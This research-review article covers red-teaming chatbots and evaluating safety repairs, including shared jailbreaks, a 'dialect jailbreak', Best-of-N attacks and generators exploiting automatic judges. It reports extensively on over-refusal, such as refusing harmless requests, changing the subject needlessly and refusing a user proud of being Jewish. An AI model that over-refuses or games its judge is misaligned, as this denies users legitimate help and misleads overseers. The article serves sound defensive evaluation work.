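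An attack success rate near 100% is also little evidence of whether the remaining failures are new or existed before the defence was added. For defences that only add instructions to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and without it, so those failures were unrepaired rather than new. To find out whether the same is true of the trained defences, someone would need to run the successful attacks on the models as they were before training.

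A developer learns less from repeating an automated search than from hiring a new attacker, but the repeat does show whether easy failures remain. Few remained after Liang and colleagues' repair, and a new search also succeeded less often against Samvelyan and colleagues' generators after retraining. Liang and colleagues describe the remaining failures as different in kind, involving more complex reasoning or requests whose harmfulness is debatable. These failures may be new, or the first search may have passed over them because easier ones were available. Testing the original generator on the same prompts would show which.

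Safety classifiers have trouble with unfamiliar attacks too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public classifiers on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 that he wrote for the study. The most accurate classifier overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, got 91.0% of the published prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

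The two sets of prompts aren't directly comparable, because more than a third of the published ones were harmless and almost all the new ones were harmful. But this difference can't explain most of Qwen3Guard's drop. Even if it classified every harmless prompt correctly, it must have caught more than 80% of the harmful published prompts, and it caught at most 36% of the harmful new ones. Young suspects that the classifiers had trained on some of the published prompts. His own prompts, many of which present a harmful request as research or business, may also have been harder.

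### What a repair is worth if some attack still works

An attacker who can try every kind of attack will use the one that works best, so the overall success rate becomes the largest f_k instead of a weighted average. In the example with insults and role play, the repair lowers this rate from 50% to 20%. But a real chatbot faces far more than two kinds of attack, and if a hundred of them work about equally well, repairing one barely changes the largest rate.

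This is the best argument that repair only moves failures, and Nasr and colleagues' results support it. They add that security differs from most machine learning, where a model that has learned only familiar cases is still useful. Attackers deliberately look for unfamiliar cases. Automation makes this worse for the developer, because a program can search for the next weakness as easily as another program found the last one.

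However, this argument applies only to people who are looking for a chatbot's worst reply. Someone who asks "Should I hurt myself?" is not searching for a weakness, and won't change the question because the chatbot now answers it well. Since people like this keep sending the same mix of messages, any reduction in the failure rate on those messages reduces harm. They are probably the majority, since Xu and colleagues classed only about a quarter of BlenderBot 3's public conversations as adversarial. A repair could still hurt them by creating new failures in ordinary conversation, so it is worth testing for these even if attackers never exploit them.

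Repairs can also be worthwhile against real attackers. The near-zero rates for ACT show that the gains on attacks that supplied no training data are real, even if a better attacker would reduce them. Nasr and colleagues used ample computing power and say they were not trying to measure how hard each defence is to break, so a defence that fails after days of expert work could get the same score as one that fails in a minute. They also accept that screening classifiers are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

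Where researchers have measured the effort needed to find a failure, repairs have usually increased it. For example, Ziegler and colleagues' contractors needed twice as long to find a failure in the final classifier. The extra 13 minutes halves the number of failures an attacker can find in a day, though it may not deter many attackers.

Making jailbreaks harder to find protects much less if attackers share them. One person may need 100 hours to discover a jailbreak that works on nearly any request, but everyone else can then copy it in seconds. How long it keeps working depends on how quickly the developer responds. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that trains away newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. An attacker might get only a few useful answers in that time, because most of the work in a serious plot happens away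 from the chatbot.

Most tests miss this benefit because a tester who finds a jailbreak can use it on a whole list of harmful requests before any repair takes place. In the safety case, the developer therefore also runs the repair during the test, either every 24 hours or after the tester has had as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day. The protection still depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak, which is harder when a single attacker keeps it secret and uses it sparingly.

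## What do the repairs cost in ordinary conversation?

Training on each batch of failures can also make the chatbot refuse more harmless messages. Most users aren't attacking the chatbot, so they receive most of these refusals.

### How training on failures causes over-refusal

The conversations that attackers produce are mostly harmful, but many of the words in them are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. When a generator learns to refuse this request, "Can you help me" and "create a video" can also become cues for refusal.

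To test this, Xue and colleagues trained an uncensored version of Llama 3 to minimize

α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

They then had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving them legally. GPT-4o also rewrote these harmless versions so that they resembled the originals less. The table shows how often the generator refused them.

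| Harmless request | Before training | Harmful examples only (α = 1) | Both kinds of example (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Loosest rewrite | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

With only harmful examples, the generator may have learned to refuse everything. The last column is better evidence that it learned cues, because the generator refused less often as the requests became less like the harmful originals.

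A judge that checks only for harm makes this worse. Suppose it gives a reply 1 point if it finds no harm and 0 otherwise, and it flags a good answer to some harmless request with probability q. Answering then scores 1 − q on average, while refusing always scores 1, so reinforcement learning favours refusal wherever the judge sometimes raises a false alarm. When Xue and colleagues trained the same generator with a rule that checked only whether replies were harmful, its refusal rate on a difficult set of harmless requests rose from 17% to 98%. It still refused no school maths problems, which presumably never set off the rule.

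### Lost precision and changes of subject

Dinan and colleagues tested each version of their classifier on the same Wikipedia comments. Over three rounds of attacks, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 1,000 offensive comments in the test, the final classifier caught about 45 more than the original and wrongly flagged about 205 additional harmless ones.

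The control classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages and kept a precision of 82.2%, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the loss. Obscenities are common in ordinary insults but rare in harmless comments. The attacks mostly avoided obscenities, so the classifier trained on attacks probably had to rely on cues that also appear in harmless comments. Its safe training messages came from friendly small talk, and none were written to resemble the attacks. Dinan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on attacks, and that threshold may have been too low for Wikipedia.

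In the baked-in generators that Xu and colleagues trained, the cost appeared as changes of subject. One of them changed the subject in 66.1% of Reddit conversations but only 0.2% of friendly chats. Xu and colleagues could control this by giving more or less weight to the training examples whose replies they had replaced:

| Weight on replaced replies | Subject changes, Reddit | Replies flagged as unsafe, Reddit | Subject changes, friendly chats |
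|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 7.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 29.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 49.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 66.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Many of the Reddit conversations contained abuse, and the method was supposed to change the subject in response, so the 66.1% is not an over-refusal rate. But the classifier used for this check flagged only 10% of the original generator's replies, so most of the subject changes replaced a reply that it would have passed. The last increase in weight lowered the share of flagged replies by another 1.2 percentage points and raised the share of subject changes by 17 points. Testing only on friendly chats would have missed almost all of this.

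People sometimes disliked the extra caution. Xu and colleagues also tried a classifier that steered the chatbot away from sensitive topics such as politics, religion and medical advice. With it, the chatbot changed the subject in 8% of its replies in ordinary chats, and people preferred the unscreened chatbot in 63% of comparisons. When the safety classifier was added as well, the chatbot changed the subject just as often, but people no longer had a preference. Xu and colleagues could not explain this, so the first result may be partly chance.

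### Why small false-alarm rates matter

Unsafe replies are rare in ordinary use, so even a low false-alarm rate can block far more harmless replies than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and retraining changes its safety classifier as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| Share of harmless replies blocked | 0.5% | 1.5% |
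| Unsafe replies caught | 800 | 950 |
| Harmless replies blocked | 4,995 | 14,985 |
| Precision | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The retrained classifier catches 150 more unsafe replies but also blocks 9,990 more harmless ones, about 67 for each extra unsafe reply it catches. The same change would look like a large improvement to a developer who saw only the F1 score on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe replies, where it would rise from 89% to 97%.

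Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. Blocking 67 harmless chemistry answers to stop one set of nerve agent instructions is worthwhile, but blocking 67 harmless replies to stop a mild insult probably isn't. Anthropic's second version of Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean about 3,800 more refusals in the same traffic.

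### Over-refusal in 2025 and 2026

Chatbots differ enormously in how often they refuse harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* tested 21 open models, mostly from earlier generations, on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, along with some harmful ones. These are some of its results:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that drew unsafe replies |
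|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of unsafe replies to harmful ones (r = −0.03), so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. Qwen did well on both measures, while Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and gave unsafe replies to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. But these models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that a developer can reduce one model's refusals without making it less safe. If the developer changes only the threshold at which a classifier blocks a message, catching more harmful messages also means blocking more harmless ones.

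The trade-off also appears in repairs to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares two earlier safety training methods, R2D and SafeChain. R2D made models refuse most harmful requests but also many more harmless ones. SafeChain reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection. The paper's own method still caused noticeable over-refusal in some settings.

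Commercial classifiers make the same errors. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five moderation services in 2024, using equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. On one dataset of short posts, the services wrongly flagged 41% to 77% of the harmless texts. On another, where the hate speech was machine-written and mostly implicit, Google's Perspective API wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75% of the hateful ones. These datasets are difficult, so the error rates would be lower in everyday traffic.

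### Which users get refused

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between groups. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts in a collection about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote that Judaism was their heritage and they were proud to be Jewish. Its stated reason was that a response might seem discriminatory.

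The moderation services made similar mistakes. Google's text-moderation service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The services also tended to flag harmless speech about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, but most of them missed much of the hate speech about disabled people.

Retraining on failure cases could make these differences worse. In the 2019 study, the attacks targeted protected groups more often than ordinary offensive messages did. If retraining adds more attacks that mention a group than harmless messages that do, the classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign that a message is offensive.

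The meaning of some words depends on who uses them. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 social media posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed. At least five community members had labelled each post. No system reliably agreed with them, and every system did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed how models justified their decisions more than the decisions themselves.

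The test was hard because the people labelling the posts were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, information that a classifier given only the post doesn't have. Chance and Chang also treated any "unsafe" label from Llama Guard as a "derogatory" label, although the post may have been flagged for something else. Whatever the reason for the error, a person posting in their own community would still lose the post.

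Evidence on dialect is mixed. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested image generators on prompts in five non-standard varieties of English. One text filter blocked too many harmless dialect prompts, while OpenAI's moderation service missed too many harmful ones. The image generators handled the dialects much like standard English, so the unequal treatment came mainly from the text safety layers.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had two chatbots complete fragments of Wikipedia sentences on sensitive subjects. Qwen3 never refused. Google's Gemma 3 refused or evaded 7.5 percentage points more often when the user introduced himself as Black than when he introduced himself as White. Instructions written in African American English or Singlish without an introduction drew far fewer refusals than instructions that followed one, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak".

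Leaving out the introduction seems to explain most of the drop. From about 2,200 prompts in each version, Gemma gave 630 evasive replies to the user who introduced himself as Black, 116 to African American English, and 95 to standard English with no introduction. Speakers of African American English did slightly worse than speakers of standard English, although Singlish drew only 16 evasive replies. Nearly all of the 1,743 failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were explicit refusals. Some may reflect confusion about a sentence fragment rather than caution, but that doesn't explain why the rate changed with the user's stated race.

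There are fewer measurements for people who describe their own distress. The risk is similar, because training on attacks that mention self-harm could make the topic itself a cue to change the subject. A person who writes "I used to hurt myself and I'd like to talk about it" might then get the same reply as an attacker, and a judge that checks only for harm would accept it.

### Remedies and their effects

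The most direct remedy is to train on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues used the 248 requests from which GPT-4o had removed the harmful part, this time paired with helpful answers. They compared these with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The table gives results for the uncensored Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | Before safety training | With ordinary instructions | With matched requests |
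|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| General requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Difficult harmless requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched requests caused far less over-refusal, although there were only about a ninetieth as many. The generator still refused most of the difficult harmless requests. Xue and colleagues write that their method reduces refusals to below the level before training, but every refusal rate in the table is higher than it was then. Protection also weakened slightly. With looser rewrites instead, the generator refused 60.3% of general requests and let through 4.2% of the harmful ones, so the choice of look-alikes affected both error rates.

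The comparison may understate the value of ordinary instructions. A generator that refuses 96% of school maths problems after 22,000 examples of helpful answers was probably trained on a badly balanced mixture, and a better balance might narrow the gap. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss evasions. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely only on the number of helpful examples.

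Changing the judge removes the automatic reward for refusing. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) gives GPT-5.1 instructions for deciding whether a model has refused a harmless request without good reason. If a developer used such a judge in training and deducted c points for each needless refusal, refusing a harmless request would score 1 − c and answering it would score 1 − q, so answering would score higher whenever q is smaller than c. If c is too large, though, the generator may start to answer harmful requests that the judge mistakes for harmless ones.

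Several of the repairs above included a similar penalty. Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO (with its smaller attacker) made the generator safer, and it still answered as many harmless requests as before. Penalizing needless changes of subject improved BlenderBot 3's replies without making them less safe. Such training isn't always enough. ARES also used harmless requests, but its generator still refused slightly more of them.

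Developers can also reduce mistaken refusals without retraining. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, noticed that when a safety-trained model wrongly refuses, words that would begin an answer are often still among its likely next words. Their method compares the model's word probabilities with and without an instruction to be extremely cautious, and uses the difference to adjust the probability of refusing. Across five datasets, it reduced refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% on average and increased refusals of harmful ones by 0.13%.

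The two-stage systems of Xu and colleagues are the clearest early case of safety and ordinary conversation improving together. Their classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue stopped more failures than the earlier one and interrupted fewer friendly chats, which changing the threshold alone could not have achieved. The semi-supervised classifier changed the subject just as rarely, in 0.3% of replies, but gave less protection than the other two. One likely reason for the improvement is that the new training data contained 42,049 safe messages and 27,225 offensive ones from the same conversations, so the classifier could learn from harmless replies to people trying to provoke harmful ones.

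## How can a developer tell whether a repair has worked?

A retrained system needs testing on conversations outside its training data, and a test is only useful if a poor repair would probably fail it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate how much a pass is worth. Applied to repairs, let q₁ be the probability that the test exposes a failure if the repair is poor, and q₀ the same probability if the repair is good. A pass multiplies the odds that the repair is poor by

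(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a pass divides those odds by nine. If q₁ is 0.05 and q₀ is 0.02, the odds barely change. An attack that beats almost every system, good or bad, is also a poor test. If both probabilities are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't change the odds.

### Five tests in order of strength

| Test | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
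| Replay the repaired failure cases | Training changed the replies to those conversations | The system may have memorized them |
| New cases from the same attacker | The repair covers fresh examples of that attacker's usual tricks | Other tricks may still work |
| Held-out attacks, of kinds that supplied no training data | The repair extends to some other kinds of attack | Nobody designed these attacks to beat the repaired system |
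| A new attacker trained against the repaired system | This training method, with this budget, doesn't find an easy way around the repair | Another method or a larger budget might |
| Fresh human attackers | People with this much skill and time seldom succeed | More skilled or more patient people might |

The least expensive tests are worth running first. If the system still fails on the cases it was trained on, the developer knows the repair is poor without paying people to evaluate it.

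The order assumes competent attackers, and a strong program may be a harder test than a few unmotivated volunteers. The developer can check the attackers' competence by running every attack on the original system as well. If an attacker couldn't beat the original, failing against the repaired version is little evidence that the repair worked. Kaur calls a system with a known weakness a positive control, and writes that laboratories often build one but almost never report how often their tests detect the weakness.

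Replays need this comparison too, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports on 4,923 prompts that drew no unsafe reply from a Qwen model in five tries. With up to 150 tries, 790 of them (16%) drew at least one. The overall share of unsafe replies stayed at about 7.5%, so the first five tries had missed these failures. A prompt that draws a harmful reply 5% of the time has a 77% chance of drawing none in five tries. A developer would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

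Randomness can also make a useless repair look good. Suppose a developer collects prompts that each drew a harmful reply once, and each has a 30% chance of drawing one again. Replaying every prompt once on the unrepaired system would produce about 70% fewer failures.

New cases from the same attacker are often less varied than their number suggests. If n attacks come in groups of m similar ones, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, Kaur gives the effective number of independent attacks as roughly

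n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 attacks come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only as much information as about 294 independent attacks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 independent prompts for each version of the system. Even a perfect score on the 520 prompts of AdvBench is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57%, at 95% confidence.

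Held-out attacks avoid some of this repetition, but only if they come from a different source than the training attacks. Checkervarty tested probes on kinds of harmful reply that were not in the probes' training data. The probes ranked a harmful reply above a harmless one 86% of the time in machine-written conversations, but only 75% of the time in examples from existing datasets. For instruction following, the figures were 80% and 59%. A developer who uses the same language model to write the training and held-out attacks may therefore overestimate how well the repair works on other attacks.

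Next, the developer should train a new attacker against the repaired system, since an old attacker may keep using tricks that no longer work. For a fair comparison, the developer should also train a second attacker against the original system with the same budget. Testing with a new attacker can give a very different result from a fixed test. The SEAS generator, for example, did well on a fixed test but usually failed against an updated attacker.

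Human attackers are expensive to hire, and they provide fewer independent trials than the number of messages they send. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, because an attacker chooses each message in light of the previous replies. If five people attack the repaired system separately and all fail, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of similar people would succeed. Recording how long each success takes, as Ziegler and colleagues did, yields more information from a small number of attackers.

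### When one judge does every job

In an automated repair, the same judge may select the training data, reward the generator and score the result. The harmful replies it misses are then missed at every stage, so the score can become nearly perfect while those replies remain as common as before.

The true failure rate depends on the judge's precision and recall:

true failure rate = share of replies flagged × precision / recall

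Suppose the judge flags 40% of the original generator's replies, with 90% precision and 90% recall. The true failure rate is then also 40%. After retraining, the judge flags 10% of replies, with 80% precision. Training has mostly removed the harmful replies the judge can detect, so its recall on the remaining ones is only 50%. The true failure rate is now 0.10 × 0.80 / 0.50, or 16%. The reported rate has fallen by 75%, but the true rate has fallen by 60%.

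These figures are invented, but MART showed a larger gap of the same kind between its reward model's scores and human ratings.

Recent measurements suggest that automatic judges are least reliable on replies to attacks, where developers need them most. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 6,642 such replies. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges often did little better than guessing. For replies from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge's chance of scoring a harmful reply above a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

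The replies were unusually hard to judge, because people labelled only those that another automatic judge had already flagged. This left out most of the plain refusals, which any judge should recognise. The four judges were also fairly old open models. The results still show that a flagged reply may well be harmless, but they don't mean that automatic judges are useless on ordinary replies.

False alarms matter most when an attacker makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply as harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, the attack would almost certainly be counted as a success against a chatbot that never wrote anything harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers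 multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

Changing the judge can also change which system looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which the same attack had these success rates against two older Claude models:

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

A developer comparing an original and a repaired system could get the same kind of reversal if retraining changes the style of the replies.

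A generator trained on a judge's scores may also learn easy ways to exploit the judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted punctuation-only answers to reasoning questions up to 35% of the time.

The final test should therefore use a judge that played no part in the training. Adding more judges helps less than it seems, because they often make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when three of the judges were wrong about a reply, the fourth was usually wrong too, and averaging their scores didn't solve the problem.

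The best check is to have people label a random sample of replies from both versions, without telling them which version each reply came from. The sample must include replies that the judge passed, or people can't find the failures it missed. If people check 300 passed replies and find nothing harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed replies are harmful.

### Estimating what the attacks have missed

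An attacker will usually leave some failures undiscovered, but the ones it has found can be used to estimate how often a new type would turn up. The developer sorts the failures by type and counts the types that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate is then

chance that the next failure is of an unseen type ≈ types seen once / all failures found

Good published this method in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025).

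If an attacker has found 1,000 failures, and 25 types occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 25/1,000, or 2.5%. The estimate treats each failure in the collection as if it were the next to arrive. A failure would then be of a new type only if no other failure shared its type, which is true of 25 of the 1,000.

The 2.5% is a share of failures, not of attempts. If the attacker needed 20,000 attempts to find the 1,000 failures, the chance that its next attempt would reveal a new type of failure is about 25 in 20,000, or 0.125%.

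It is also only a rough figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the estimate. With probability at least 1 − γ, its error is no more than

1/N + 2.42 √( ln(4/γ) / N )

where N is the number of failures. For 1,000 failures and 95% confidence, this is 16 percentage points. The guarantee has to cover every possible mix of types, so the actual error is usually much smaller. But the calculation alone can't prove that the true figure is close to 2.5%.

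More importantly, the estimate applies only if the next failure comes from the attacker that produced the sample, with the same chance of each type. An attacker that keeps asking about invisibility will produce few types that occur only once, so the estimate will be low, even though another attacker might find a new type of failure on its first attempt.

Software testers have the same problem when they use fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of inputs to find bugs. *STADS* (2018) reports that an estimate from one run is fairly representative of other runs that test the same program for the same time, with the same fuzzer and starting inputs. Estimates are less reliable early in a run, while the fuzzer is still adapting to its results. For the same reason, a developer should stop training the attacker before collecting the sample. A repair also changes which failures occur, so the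 developer needs to collect a new sample from the repaired system.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type of failure. If a developer sorts 1,000 failures into five broad categories, each category will probably occur many times, which makes the estimate zero. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests a definition that suits repairs, in which a failure is new if the existing fixes wouldn't prevent it.

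A developer who checks the estimate after every batch and stops when it looks good may be misled by one lucky batch. Li and colleagues' method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new type of failure, and this limit stays valid however often the developer checks it.

They tested the method on recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 types. Bringing the limit below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. When an automatic judge labelled most sessions and the method checked only a sample against the correct labels, it needed 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. A language model supplied the "correct" labels in this experiment, so the result shows how checking could save human effort but not how accurate the labels were.

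Neither method accounts for severity. The chance of an unseen type may be tiny, but that type could be the most dangerous one, and no practical amount of random testing can rule this out.

### Why fixed tests wear out

A fixed test becomes less informative as developers use it. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) released a set of automatic safety tests for chatbots and warned that the tests were "gameable". One test gives the chatbot 180 inputs in each of four settings, from friendly chat to attacks from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. A list of offensive words, a safety classifier and, optionally, Google's Perspective then check the replies.

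A developer could unintentionally overfit a generator to this test, because the inputs are public and the safety classifier was trained partly on the 2019 attacks, which many developers also use. A generator that learned to avoid what this classifier flags would score well even if it still wrote other kinds of harmful replies. On 500 labelled messages from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the classifier missed 51% of the unsafe ones, Perspective missed 65% and the word list missed 93%. The 2021 paper therefore treats the automatic tests as a first check and adds tests with human raters.

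A test can overstate how well a repair works if the developer uses it to choose between versions, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a developer produces 20 repaired versions that all have a true failure rate of 10%, and tests each on 200 prompts. If their errors are independent, the best version will fail on about 6% of the prompts by luck. Reporting that figure would make the repair look better than it is. The developer needs to test the chosen version on a second set of prompts, kept aside until after the choice.

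Recent results fit this pattern but don't prove it. Qwen3Guard did far worse on Young's new prompts than on published ones, though the new ones may also have been harder. Repairs that AI agents had tuned to one jailbreak test hardly helped on others. Kaur describes wear as a natural consequence of publishing test sets, but doesn't measure it. To measure it directly, researchers would have to write one large set of prompts, publish a random half and keep the other half secret. If later systems did better on the published half, a difference in difficulty couldn't explain the gap.

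Kaur recommends that independent organizations keep test collections private. This would keep the tests useful for longer, though developers could still learn about them from repeated scores. A private test can also become outdated as attackers invent new methods.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a developer has retrained a chatbot's generator on 1,000 machine-generated failures. The first four rows of the table show how often an attack drew a harmful reply, according to a judge not used in the training. Each percentage, except those for the replays, comes from 2,000 independent conversations.

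| Test | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed failure cases | 80% | 4% |
| New cases from the same attacker | 20% | 6% |
| Held-out attacks | 18% | 16% |
| New attacker trained against each version | 71% | 69% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 9% |

The original generator fails only 80% of the replays because its replies vary, so the repair lowered the failure rate by 76 percentage points rather than 96. The repaired generator also does much better on new cases from the same attacker, so it has learned more than the exact training conversations.

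There is little sign that the repair extends further. The two-point fall on held-out attacks has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points, so it could be due to chance. Even if the fall is real, it may only reflect that the repaired generator refuses more of everything, since its refusal rate on harmless requests also rose by six points. The new attacker's results provide no evidence of a broader repair either.

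The developer should conclude only that the repair works against one attacker's methods, not that the chatbot is safer in general. Whether to release the repaired version depends on how common and how serious those attacks are. Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 harmless requests a day and 100 attacks of the kind the repair targets. Each day, the repair would prevent about 14 harmful replies and cause about 6,000 extra refusals. If the attack is a widely shared jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent, the developer might accept the extra refusals for a few days while working on a better repair. If it produces mild insults, the original version is probably the better choice.

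For the next attempt, the developer could go back to the original generator and train it on more kinds of attack, along with harmless requests that resemble them. If that training data includes the held-out attacks, the developer will need new ones to test the result. The developer can wait to hire human attackers until a repair passes the cheaper tests.
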